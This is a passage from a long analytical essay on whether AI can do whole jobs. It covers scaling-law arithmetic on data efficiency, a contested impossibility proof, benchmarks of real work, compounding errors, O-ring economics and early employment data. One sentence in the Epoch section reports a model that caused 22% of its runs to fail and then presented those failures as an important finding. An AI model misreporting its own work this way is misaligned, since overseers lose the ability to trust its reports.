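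Sensory data is a stronger reply, since counting it can reduce the gap from 50,000 to 100. Patel objects that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the missing data can't be what makes people clever. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a child could do without all of them at once, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf child still sees. The estimate of 100 billion sensory tokens over 18 years is also rather arbitrary. It works out to about 260 per waking second, and dividing up a view of a busy street more finely would give a much larger number.

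Patel also argues that better data explains most recent progress. He cites Epoch AI's finding that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that rivals can train on a model's answers but can't copy its training methods so easily. This inference is doubtful, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good. If a model learned to prove theorems because of a better algorithm, a rival who trained on its proofs would benefit from that algorithm without seeing it.

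Even so, inefficient learning need not stop AI from taking over common tasks. Patel accepts that a company can spend heavily on training a model and still make a profit, since it pays for each skill only once. He viewed the argument from data less favourably in 2025. He now thinks the difficulty lies mainly in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data.

### What a larger model could save

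Larger models learn more from each token, so size alone might close the gap. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (weights). If a synapse is like a parameter, models could grow 20-fold before matching the brain in size.

Patel tests this idea with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss, the measure of its errors in predicting the next token:

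$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The published exponents are $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

Training takes about $6ND$ calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best choice by writing $D$ in terms of $N$ and setting the derivative of the loss to zero. At that point

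$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

so the size term is $b/a$ times the data term. Together, the two terms equal

$$\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

In an infinitely large model, the size term disappears. To reach the same loss, that model needs an amount of data $D'$ for which

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} \approx 8.5$$

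Making a model infinitely large would therefore reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Making it 20 times larger, the size of the brain, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact exponents, although the original ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph and found that the software fitting the formula had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula with equal exponents. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that size and data affect each other, and raised the sum of the two terms to a further power $k$. That power cancels out here, because it applies to both sides of the equation. The saving in the last column follows from each pair of exponents:

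| Fit | $a$ | $b$ | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

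The reduction in data is much larger for a model that is small for its data. Developers often train such models because they are cheap to run, sometimes with 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 or so that make the best use of computing power. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, an infinitely large model would need about 180 times less data than one with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. But by Patel's figures, the largest models use around 20 tokens per parameter, so the figure of 8.5 is more relevant to them.

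An infinitely large model is also far outside the range researchers have tested. Videau and colleagues found that the original formula makes its largest errors when model size and data are most out of balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse the further they extrapolate to larger training runs.

More importantly, the formula describes one way of training, and people may learn differently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested other ways on 200 million tokens of web text, the same number Patel estimates for a childhood. With standard methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually increased the loss, because the model fitted the quirks of its small dataset. Raising the penalty on large weights to 30 times its usual value worked better.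 They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes could match the standard method with about 5.2 times less data, given unlimited computing power.

Developers can also reuse data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Developers can also have a model rewrite the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used 32 rewrites of each document and reduced the real data needed by a factor of 1.48. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised that factor to 1.8. An existing language model wrote the added text, so some of the gain may come from the far larger dataset used to train that model.

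Multiplying all these savings gives 8.5 × 4 × 5.2 × 1.8, or about 320 times, which overstates the total because the savings overlap. Even that would leave a gap of more than 150 times at the low end of Patel's range for language. But if sensory data counts, a 320-fold saving would close the gap at the low end and most of it at the high end. The claim that models are hopelessly inefficient therefore depends heavily on excluding what people see, hear and touch.

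The formula also measures average success at predicting web text. It doesn't show how many corrected invoices a fully trained model needs before it can handle a new supplier's, which is what matters to an employer. Patel is right that enlarging today's models won't give them human sample efficiency, but the formula can't rule out a better training method that would.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

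*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, claiming to prove that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a practical amount of time. If that were true, neither better algorithms nor perfect data would help.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contains no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that behaves like a person is certain to exist. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, that does slightly better than guessing:

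$$P(\text{human-like response}) \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. Of the $m$ possible behaviours, a person might show $h$, so random guessing succeeds with probability $h/m$. The number of bits needed to describe the situation is $n$. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Suppose a clerk can pay an invoice, reject it, query it or put it on hold, and people would either query or hold a certain invoice. Random guessing gives a human-like response half the time, so the program needs to do only a little better than that. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

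The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer, and is promised that either some short, fast program always predicts the answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a fast solution to this puzzle would give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

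Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on new ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, the first case would be true. Otherwise, the second would be. She would have solved the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so her fast method can't exist.

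van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly. They argue that real engineers have worse data and higher standards than Dr. Ingenia, so their task must be even harder.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The proof needs a method that can learn from almost any source of examples, including the artificial sources in the puzzle. But Dr. Ingenia set out to learn only from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method that uses such patterns could learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle, so its success wouldn't lead to a contradiction.

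Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that machines can't learn to classify these photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would also show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The theorem might still apply if part of human behaviour were unlearnable. A person with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are uninteresting unless someone shows that they matter for ordinary behaviour. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

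His objection succeeds. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner can do it. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with helpful structure, but engineers could try to build such structure in too. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long one of these hard problems must take to solve. This weakens the warning by van Rooij and colleagues that the resources needed would be "astronomical". The problems may still be intractable, because whether P equals NP remains open. In any case, a program doesn't have to behave like a person to do the work employers need. It could check invoices correctly, for example, by a method no clerk would use.

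### New proofs and unfamiliar games

The best evidence that models can go beyond their training data is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in September 2026, which can't have been in the data because nobody had published one. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work, so the agents made up for the lack of examples with extensive reasoning.

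The originality of that proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea. Other results avoid this problem. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

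These proofs show that models can do more than repeat what people have written, but they don't show that models can do without facts their training data lacks. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions in the training data, so a model can reach it with enough reasoning. No amount of reasoning will reveal a furniture company's unwritten agreement with a supplier, because it doesn't follow from anything in the data.

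In mathematics, software such as Lean can also check every step of a formal proof. A model can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the few that work, producing better training data than people have written. Most work, such as making a client's invoices easier to approve, has no such checker.

However, the checker may matter less than this suggests. OpenAI's models found their October proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, a day before anyone put it into Lean. The models could apparently tell good reasoning from bad without a formal check at every step, though training on problems with checkable answers probably helped them learn to do this. If that ability carries over to legal or financial reasoning, the lack of a checker will matter less there, but the mathematical results alone can't show whether it does.

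ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether a model can learn something new. Its puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

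The simplest explanation for the higher scores is that models have become much better at learning from a few attempts, which is what Patel said they lacked. Another is that developers responded to the new kind of test by training their models on similar games. In that case the exact games would be new to the models but the style would be familiar, and the higher scores would partly reflect better data coverage. Earlier results give this second explanation some support. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 95.8%. Yet when the format changed in March, the leading models failed almost completely, while people could handle it immediately. Scores on the next new format, on the day it comes out, will be better evidence of how well models learn than the final scores on this one.

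Games also respond to each move immediately and let the player try again, whereas an employee who misjudges an angry customer may never find out what went wrong. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is more encouraging for employers, because it suggests that the software around a model can supply some of what the model lacks.

### Whether AI could find a better way to learn

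Patel expects AI companies to deal with the hardest jobs indirectly, by automating AI research first and leaving the automated researchers to find a more efficient way of learning. Forethought thinks this is likely to work. Its argument relies on the difference between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna and can now use it to understand string theory.

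A method that AI discovers inside a data centre could therefore work in an accounts department, even if it had never been used in one. Companies could also check this during development, whereas evolution's methods were never tested on anything like office work. For example, a company might develop a method on mathematics and code, then test whether a model using it quickly learns a complicated video game, accounting software or an old government computer system.

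The examples show that learning methods can be general, but only the human example shows that they can be efficient in every field. AlphaZero played millions of games to master each board game, and Transformers needed huge collections of images, just as they had needed huge collections of text.

Forethought sees four ways to make AI learn more efficiently: better training methods, better learning within a session, artificial data made from a small amount of real data, and new approaches. One of its examples is EfficientZero, a 2021 program that reached typical human scores on Atari games after about two hours of play, partly by practising in its own model of each game. That is close to human efficiency, though in a very simple world. Forethought says it isn't clear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved, and it is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match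 people.

Forethought also expects AI to have trouble understanding the new methods it invents. Models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. A completely new method would come with only a handful of papers, so a model that learns slowly from few examples would understand it poorly. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Expert demonstrations would also become less useful once AI was better than the experts. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the time needed for a rapid series of AI-made improvements.

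All of this comes after AI has matched human researchers, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay that step significantly. AI has plenty of code to learn from, but little that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. A model that needs too much data might still discover how to need less, because this research is easier to grade than most work. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, each attempt produced a number, the loss on text the model hadn't seen. An AI could run thousands of such experiments on small models without being a quick learner itself. Finding out which improvements still work in the largest models, or in a real job, would take much more time and computing power.

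Greenblatt also expected automated AI research to arrive before models could match the best people at learning on the job. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, more than 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same data and number of calculations, companies could already afford to make it far more capable than any human. He concluded that the first efficient learners will either fall short of people or need much more computing power for each example. If they need more computing power, teaching a model one company's habits might cost more than employing a clerk.

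## From doing tasks to doing whole jobs

Even if training makes a model good at every task in a clerk's job description, the argument from data still depends on the assumption that the model can do the clerk's job. People make the same assumption when they read many widely quoted figures about AI and employment as counts of jobs, though the figures count tasks.

### What exposure scores measure

Exposure studies estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. The best known is *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), which used 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database. Human raters and GPT-4 both rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. A task counted as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could do this, and indirectly exposed if it would take extra software built around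 the model.

The main score for an occupation gives indirect exposure half the weight:

$$\text{exposure} = E_1 + 0.5 \times E_2$$

Here $E_1$ is the share of tasks that are directly exposed and $E_2$ the share that are indirectly exposed. If a clerk has ten equally important tasks, three of them directly exposed and four indirectly, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

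A job can be exposed to AI without being replaced by it. If the clerk's ten tasks each take the same time and AI halves the time for seven of them, the clerk saves 35% of the week but still takes part in every task. A company with 20 such clerks could then do the same work with 13, or keep all 20 and process more invoices. The exposure score can't show which will happen. Eloundou and colleagues say it doesn't distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that displace them.

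They also doubted that jobs divide completely into tasks, and warned that the analysis would be largely invalid if they don't. Some results were odd. For example, barbers were rated as fairly exposed because the method ignored how much each task matters to the job. The raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't worked in the occupations they rated. They also found it hard to judge tasks such as negotiations, where using a model would require several people to change their habits. The ratings date from early 2023, so they probably miss many tasks that today's agents can do.

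### Freelance projects and office tasks

A more direct method is to give AI real work and see whether a client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects include video games, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compared the two results and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

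In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which people had been paid to do. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, or an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score and 16 times what Manus had scored 13 months earlier.

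The score counts every project equally, regardless of its price. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. If Fable 5.2's successes are also mostly cheap projects, its share of the total value is below 41.3%.

The grading has also become harder to trust. In 2025 the graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is little evidence that graders agree on work that is almost good enough. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, enough to notice a broken file but perhaps not a mistake deep in a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

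AI can take work away from people even if it fails more than half the time. Suppose an AI attempt at a $200 project costs $10, the client spends $30 worth of time checking it, and a freelancer does the project if the attempt fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the average cost to the client is $235, more than the freelancer charges. The average falls to $198 at a 21% success rate and to $157 at 41.3%. In this example, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than a fifth of the time, provided the client can recognise a failure.

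*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from shorter, more typical office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations, based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. By October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 later matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably beat them.

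In the same month, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the other test of real work. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, which models already did well. It also puts the full context into a single request. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it performed worse.

Parity with human workers in such comparisons can also hide serious failures, because a report that loses for its dull layout counts the same as one that loses for an invented figure. An employer would happily accept the dull report, but the invented figure might cost more than AI had saved on all the other reports.

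### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

The maintainers of a shared software project decide which changes to accept, and they have to live with those changes afterwards. Reed noted that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. At that rate, they would accept little more than 40% of the solutions from a model that scores 80%. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so the gap isn't entirely due to AI.

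The gap exists because automatic tests check what a program does, while a maintainer also considers whether the change repeats existing code, follows the project's conventions and will make sense to the next person who edits it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build these standards into a test. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified which faults would make them reject a change outright.

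*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the test from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. The new version requires larger changes and leaves more for the model to work out. For example, the request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in related code, and a thorough engineer would fix both.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this version, but that isn't the share of changes a maintainer would accept. A solution with a fault serious enough for refusal gets zero, and the others get a percentage for quality, so

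$$\text{score} = \text{share accepted} \times \text{average quality of the accepted solutions}$$

If the accepted solutions average 80% on quality, the model passed about 61% of the tasks. The share accepted can't be lower than the score.

The stricter standard lowered the weaker models' scores most. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% on the previous version to 17.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. Models that score similarly when a request gives more detail can therefore differ greatly when they have to infer what the user wants. The best models have made real progress at inferring this, a skill that Erdil and colleagues considered hard to train.

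All three tests still supply things that an employee would have to find, ask for or look after:

| Test | What the agent receives | What the job would add |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief and all the files | Clients who change their minds, teammates, results that take months to judge |
| GDPval | The full context in one request | Working out what the task is, personal records, in-house software, talking to colleagues |
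| FrontierCode 2.0 | A request and the project's code | Discussing the change with reviewers, repairing it when something breaks a year later |

Some of these additions may be easy, since an agent can read a client's second email as well as the first. Access is harder, because a company has to decide which accounts and payments it will trust an agent with. Responsibility is harder still, because somebody has to pay the penalty for a wrong tax return. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI on intellectual tasks at a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

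### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI on three parts of his job in February 2026. He chose tasks he expected to be difficult for it and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty settings. Claude Code quickly made a site that worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Next, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data he supplied. After giving about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, he still preferred to start from scratch. Finally, he asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter and to Epoch's website, a tedious job that takes him two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have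 sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho gave AI a 5–10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job when that happened, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than the staff, for instance, they would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He guessed, in a piece published by Epoch AI, that jobs can change this way to a surprising extent, because people often don't know what else a job requires until the obvious part is done.

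By October his colleagues had turned the idea into a regular test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch's work by the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

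In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer or competing models met the standard either. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its results may not hold for an insurance office. The test also tends to understate AI's abilities over time, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped one that involved making a basic chart, since Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt. The scores therefore exclude the one task that Epoch now partly automates in its daily work.

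### How small errors multiply

Meeting 65% of the requirements can produce no acceptable work at all, because acceptable work has to meet every one. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a sequence of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure spoils the result, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

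$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

A model that seems almost perfect on a 20-step invoice could fail most of the time on a 200-step audit. To complete the audit as reliably as the invoice, it would need to make a tenth as many errors per step.

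Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this reasoning to tokens in 2023. Suppose each token has a small probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If $e$ is one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would be right 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that generate one token after another could not overcome this without a major redesign.

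The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error. But a model can write a wrong total, notice that it doesn't match the invoice and correct it, and an agent can run a test and repair what fails. If the model catches and fixes a share $c$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With 99% success per step and nine errors in ten corrected, 200 steps succeed 82% of the time instead of 13%.

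Long attempts already limit how large LeCun's $e$ could be. Mechanize's founders assumed that a single attempt at a task would soon use 500,000 tokens. To succeed half the time at that length without correcting any errors, a model could make no more than about one fatal error per 700,000 tokens. Either such errors are extremely rare or models recover from most of them, and in both cases the formula sets no fixed limit on the length of their work.

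Time horizons suggest the same thing. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task. METR's curve gives 26%. The higher figure could mean that the model corrected some of its errors, or that some long tasks were easy for it. The growth in horizons is more informative. The horizon rose about 17-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so fatal errors per hour's worth of work must have fallen by roughly the same factor, whether the models made fewer errors or fixed more of them.

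Models can also fail to look for mistakes they are able to fix. GPT-5 originally inspected the files it produced for GDPval only 15% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully, it inspected them 97% of the time, and its win rate against the experts rose by five percentage points. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, but the share of its PowerPoint files with bad formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

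Errors are hardest to correct when they also affect the checking. Astra detected the failed runs in Epoch's experiment but misidentified their cause. Similarly, a model that misinterprets a client's request can test its work thoroughly and still deliver the wrong thing. People make this mistake too, but a colleague who has spoken to the client may catch it in time.

The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent has to keep up with changing duties and follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. If each day's result were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Employees have bad days too, so how much this matters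 depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a late email to a lost customer.

### When one task stays human

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of production in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others. willdepue used this O-ring logic to explain why the last 1% of a job can be worth so much to an AI company. It also affects the worker who still does that 1%. Kremer's basic idea is

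$$Y = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $V$ is the value of a perfect product, each $q$ is the quality of one task, and $Y$ is the value of what the company actually produces.

Take a software team whose features are each worth $10,000, but only if an engineer understands what the client wants, the code works and the testing catches any serious faults. Each $q$ is the chance that one of these tasks goes well. Suppose that AI takes over coding and testing and does both better than the engineers did:

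| | Understanding | Coding | Testing | Average value of a feature | Gain if understanding rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do everything | 90% | 80% | 80% | $5,760 | $320 |
| AI does the coding and testing | 90% | 95% | 95% | $8,120 | $450 |

Being good at understanding clients is now worth 40% more per feature, because bad code ruins fewer good specifications. The engineer also has more time to understand clients. If a feature used to take a week, with one day spent understanding the client, the engineer can now handle five features a week. The gain from better understanding then rises from $320 a week to about $2,250.

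The same multiplication can be a reason for an employer to reject a cheap model. If AI got the code right only 60% of the time, the average feature would lose a quarter of its value, and the savings in wages would have to cover that loss.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied this reasoning to AI. They argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because the scores add tasks up as if they were independent. In their model, automating part of a job can even raise the worker's pay.

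Some people may still lose their jobs. The team of ten engineers in the example used to deliver ten features a week. If clients still want only ten, two engineers are now enough. All ten keep their jobs only if clients want 50. This is also the weak point in Amodei's argument about the last 10% of a job, which depends on somebody wanting ten times as much work done.

Pay in a partly automated job depends on how many people can do the remaining task. Few people are good at working out what a confused client needs, so those who are could earn more. If the remaining task is clicking "approve", almost anyone can do it, and pay may fall. O-ring logic is a good reason to expect partly automated jobs to last longer than the number of tasks AI can do would suggest, but only until AI can do the remaining task too.

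### What Claude replaced at Anthropic

In software engineering, AI has taken over the most visible part of the job, writing code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company added in September. Its engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results. Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code had come true at his own company, though later than he predicted, and the company still employed engineers.

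However, the percentage of code written by AI is a poor measure of replacement. The filing also says each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An earlier company figure, for the second quarter and against a different baseline, was only eight times. If output is 45 times as high, people could be writing four times as much code as before and still account for less than 10% of the total. In practice they probably write much less than that, since Anthropic says they now mostly direct and review.

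An increase in code also doesn't bring an equal increase in progress. METR estimated that an index of Anthropic's test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier. Code output and test scores measure different things, but the gap between the two increases is what O-ring logic would predict if writing code was never the main constraint. Engineers still have to choose what to build and wait for experiments to finish, and some of the extra code may be worth little.

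Reviewing may be the next constraint. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now adds 4,500. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours, so the engineer would have to skim most of the code, check only the risky parts or let another model review it. If engineers start approving changes that no person has read, AI will have replaced much of the reviewing too, and engineers will mainly decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

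So far, Claude has replaced most of the work of writing code at Anthropic, but not the engineer's job. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar, earlier case. In 2000, a web developer had to write a lot of code by hand to make a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. By 2025, a few lines were enough, yet employment of software engineers had grown over those 25 years.

The comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a code library, might be able to take on the next task. Erdil and colleagues would call software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with engineering expertise. Anthropic is far from that point, but the share of its code that Claude writes doesn't show whether it has hired fewer engineers than it would have without Claude.

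## What has happened to jobs so far

Employment records are better evidence of job losses than tests of AI, because a job can continue even after many of its tasks are automated. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). Those figures rule out mass unemployment, but they could hide losses in a small group of workers. Economists therefore compare workers in occupations that AI could affect with those in occupations that it mostly can't.

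### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divides them into five groups.

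OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. Had those occupations kept pace with the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

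The 19% figure mostly reflects firms hiring fewer young workers, rather than young workers losing their jobs. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. For example, a firm keeps its 45-year-old invoice clerk but doesn't hire the 23-year-old it would once have taken on.

Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. That makes some other explanations less likely. A fall in demand for software, for example, should have hurt older programmers too. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as a helper. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers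 in those that depend on tacit knowledge. This fits the view that AI learns best what people have written down.

Interest rates are the most common rival explanation. The US central bank began raising them sharply in 2022, so borrowing and expanding became expensive just as ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018:

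| Factor taken into account | Shortfall for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

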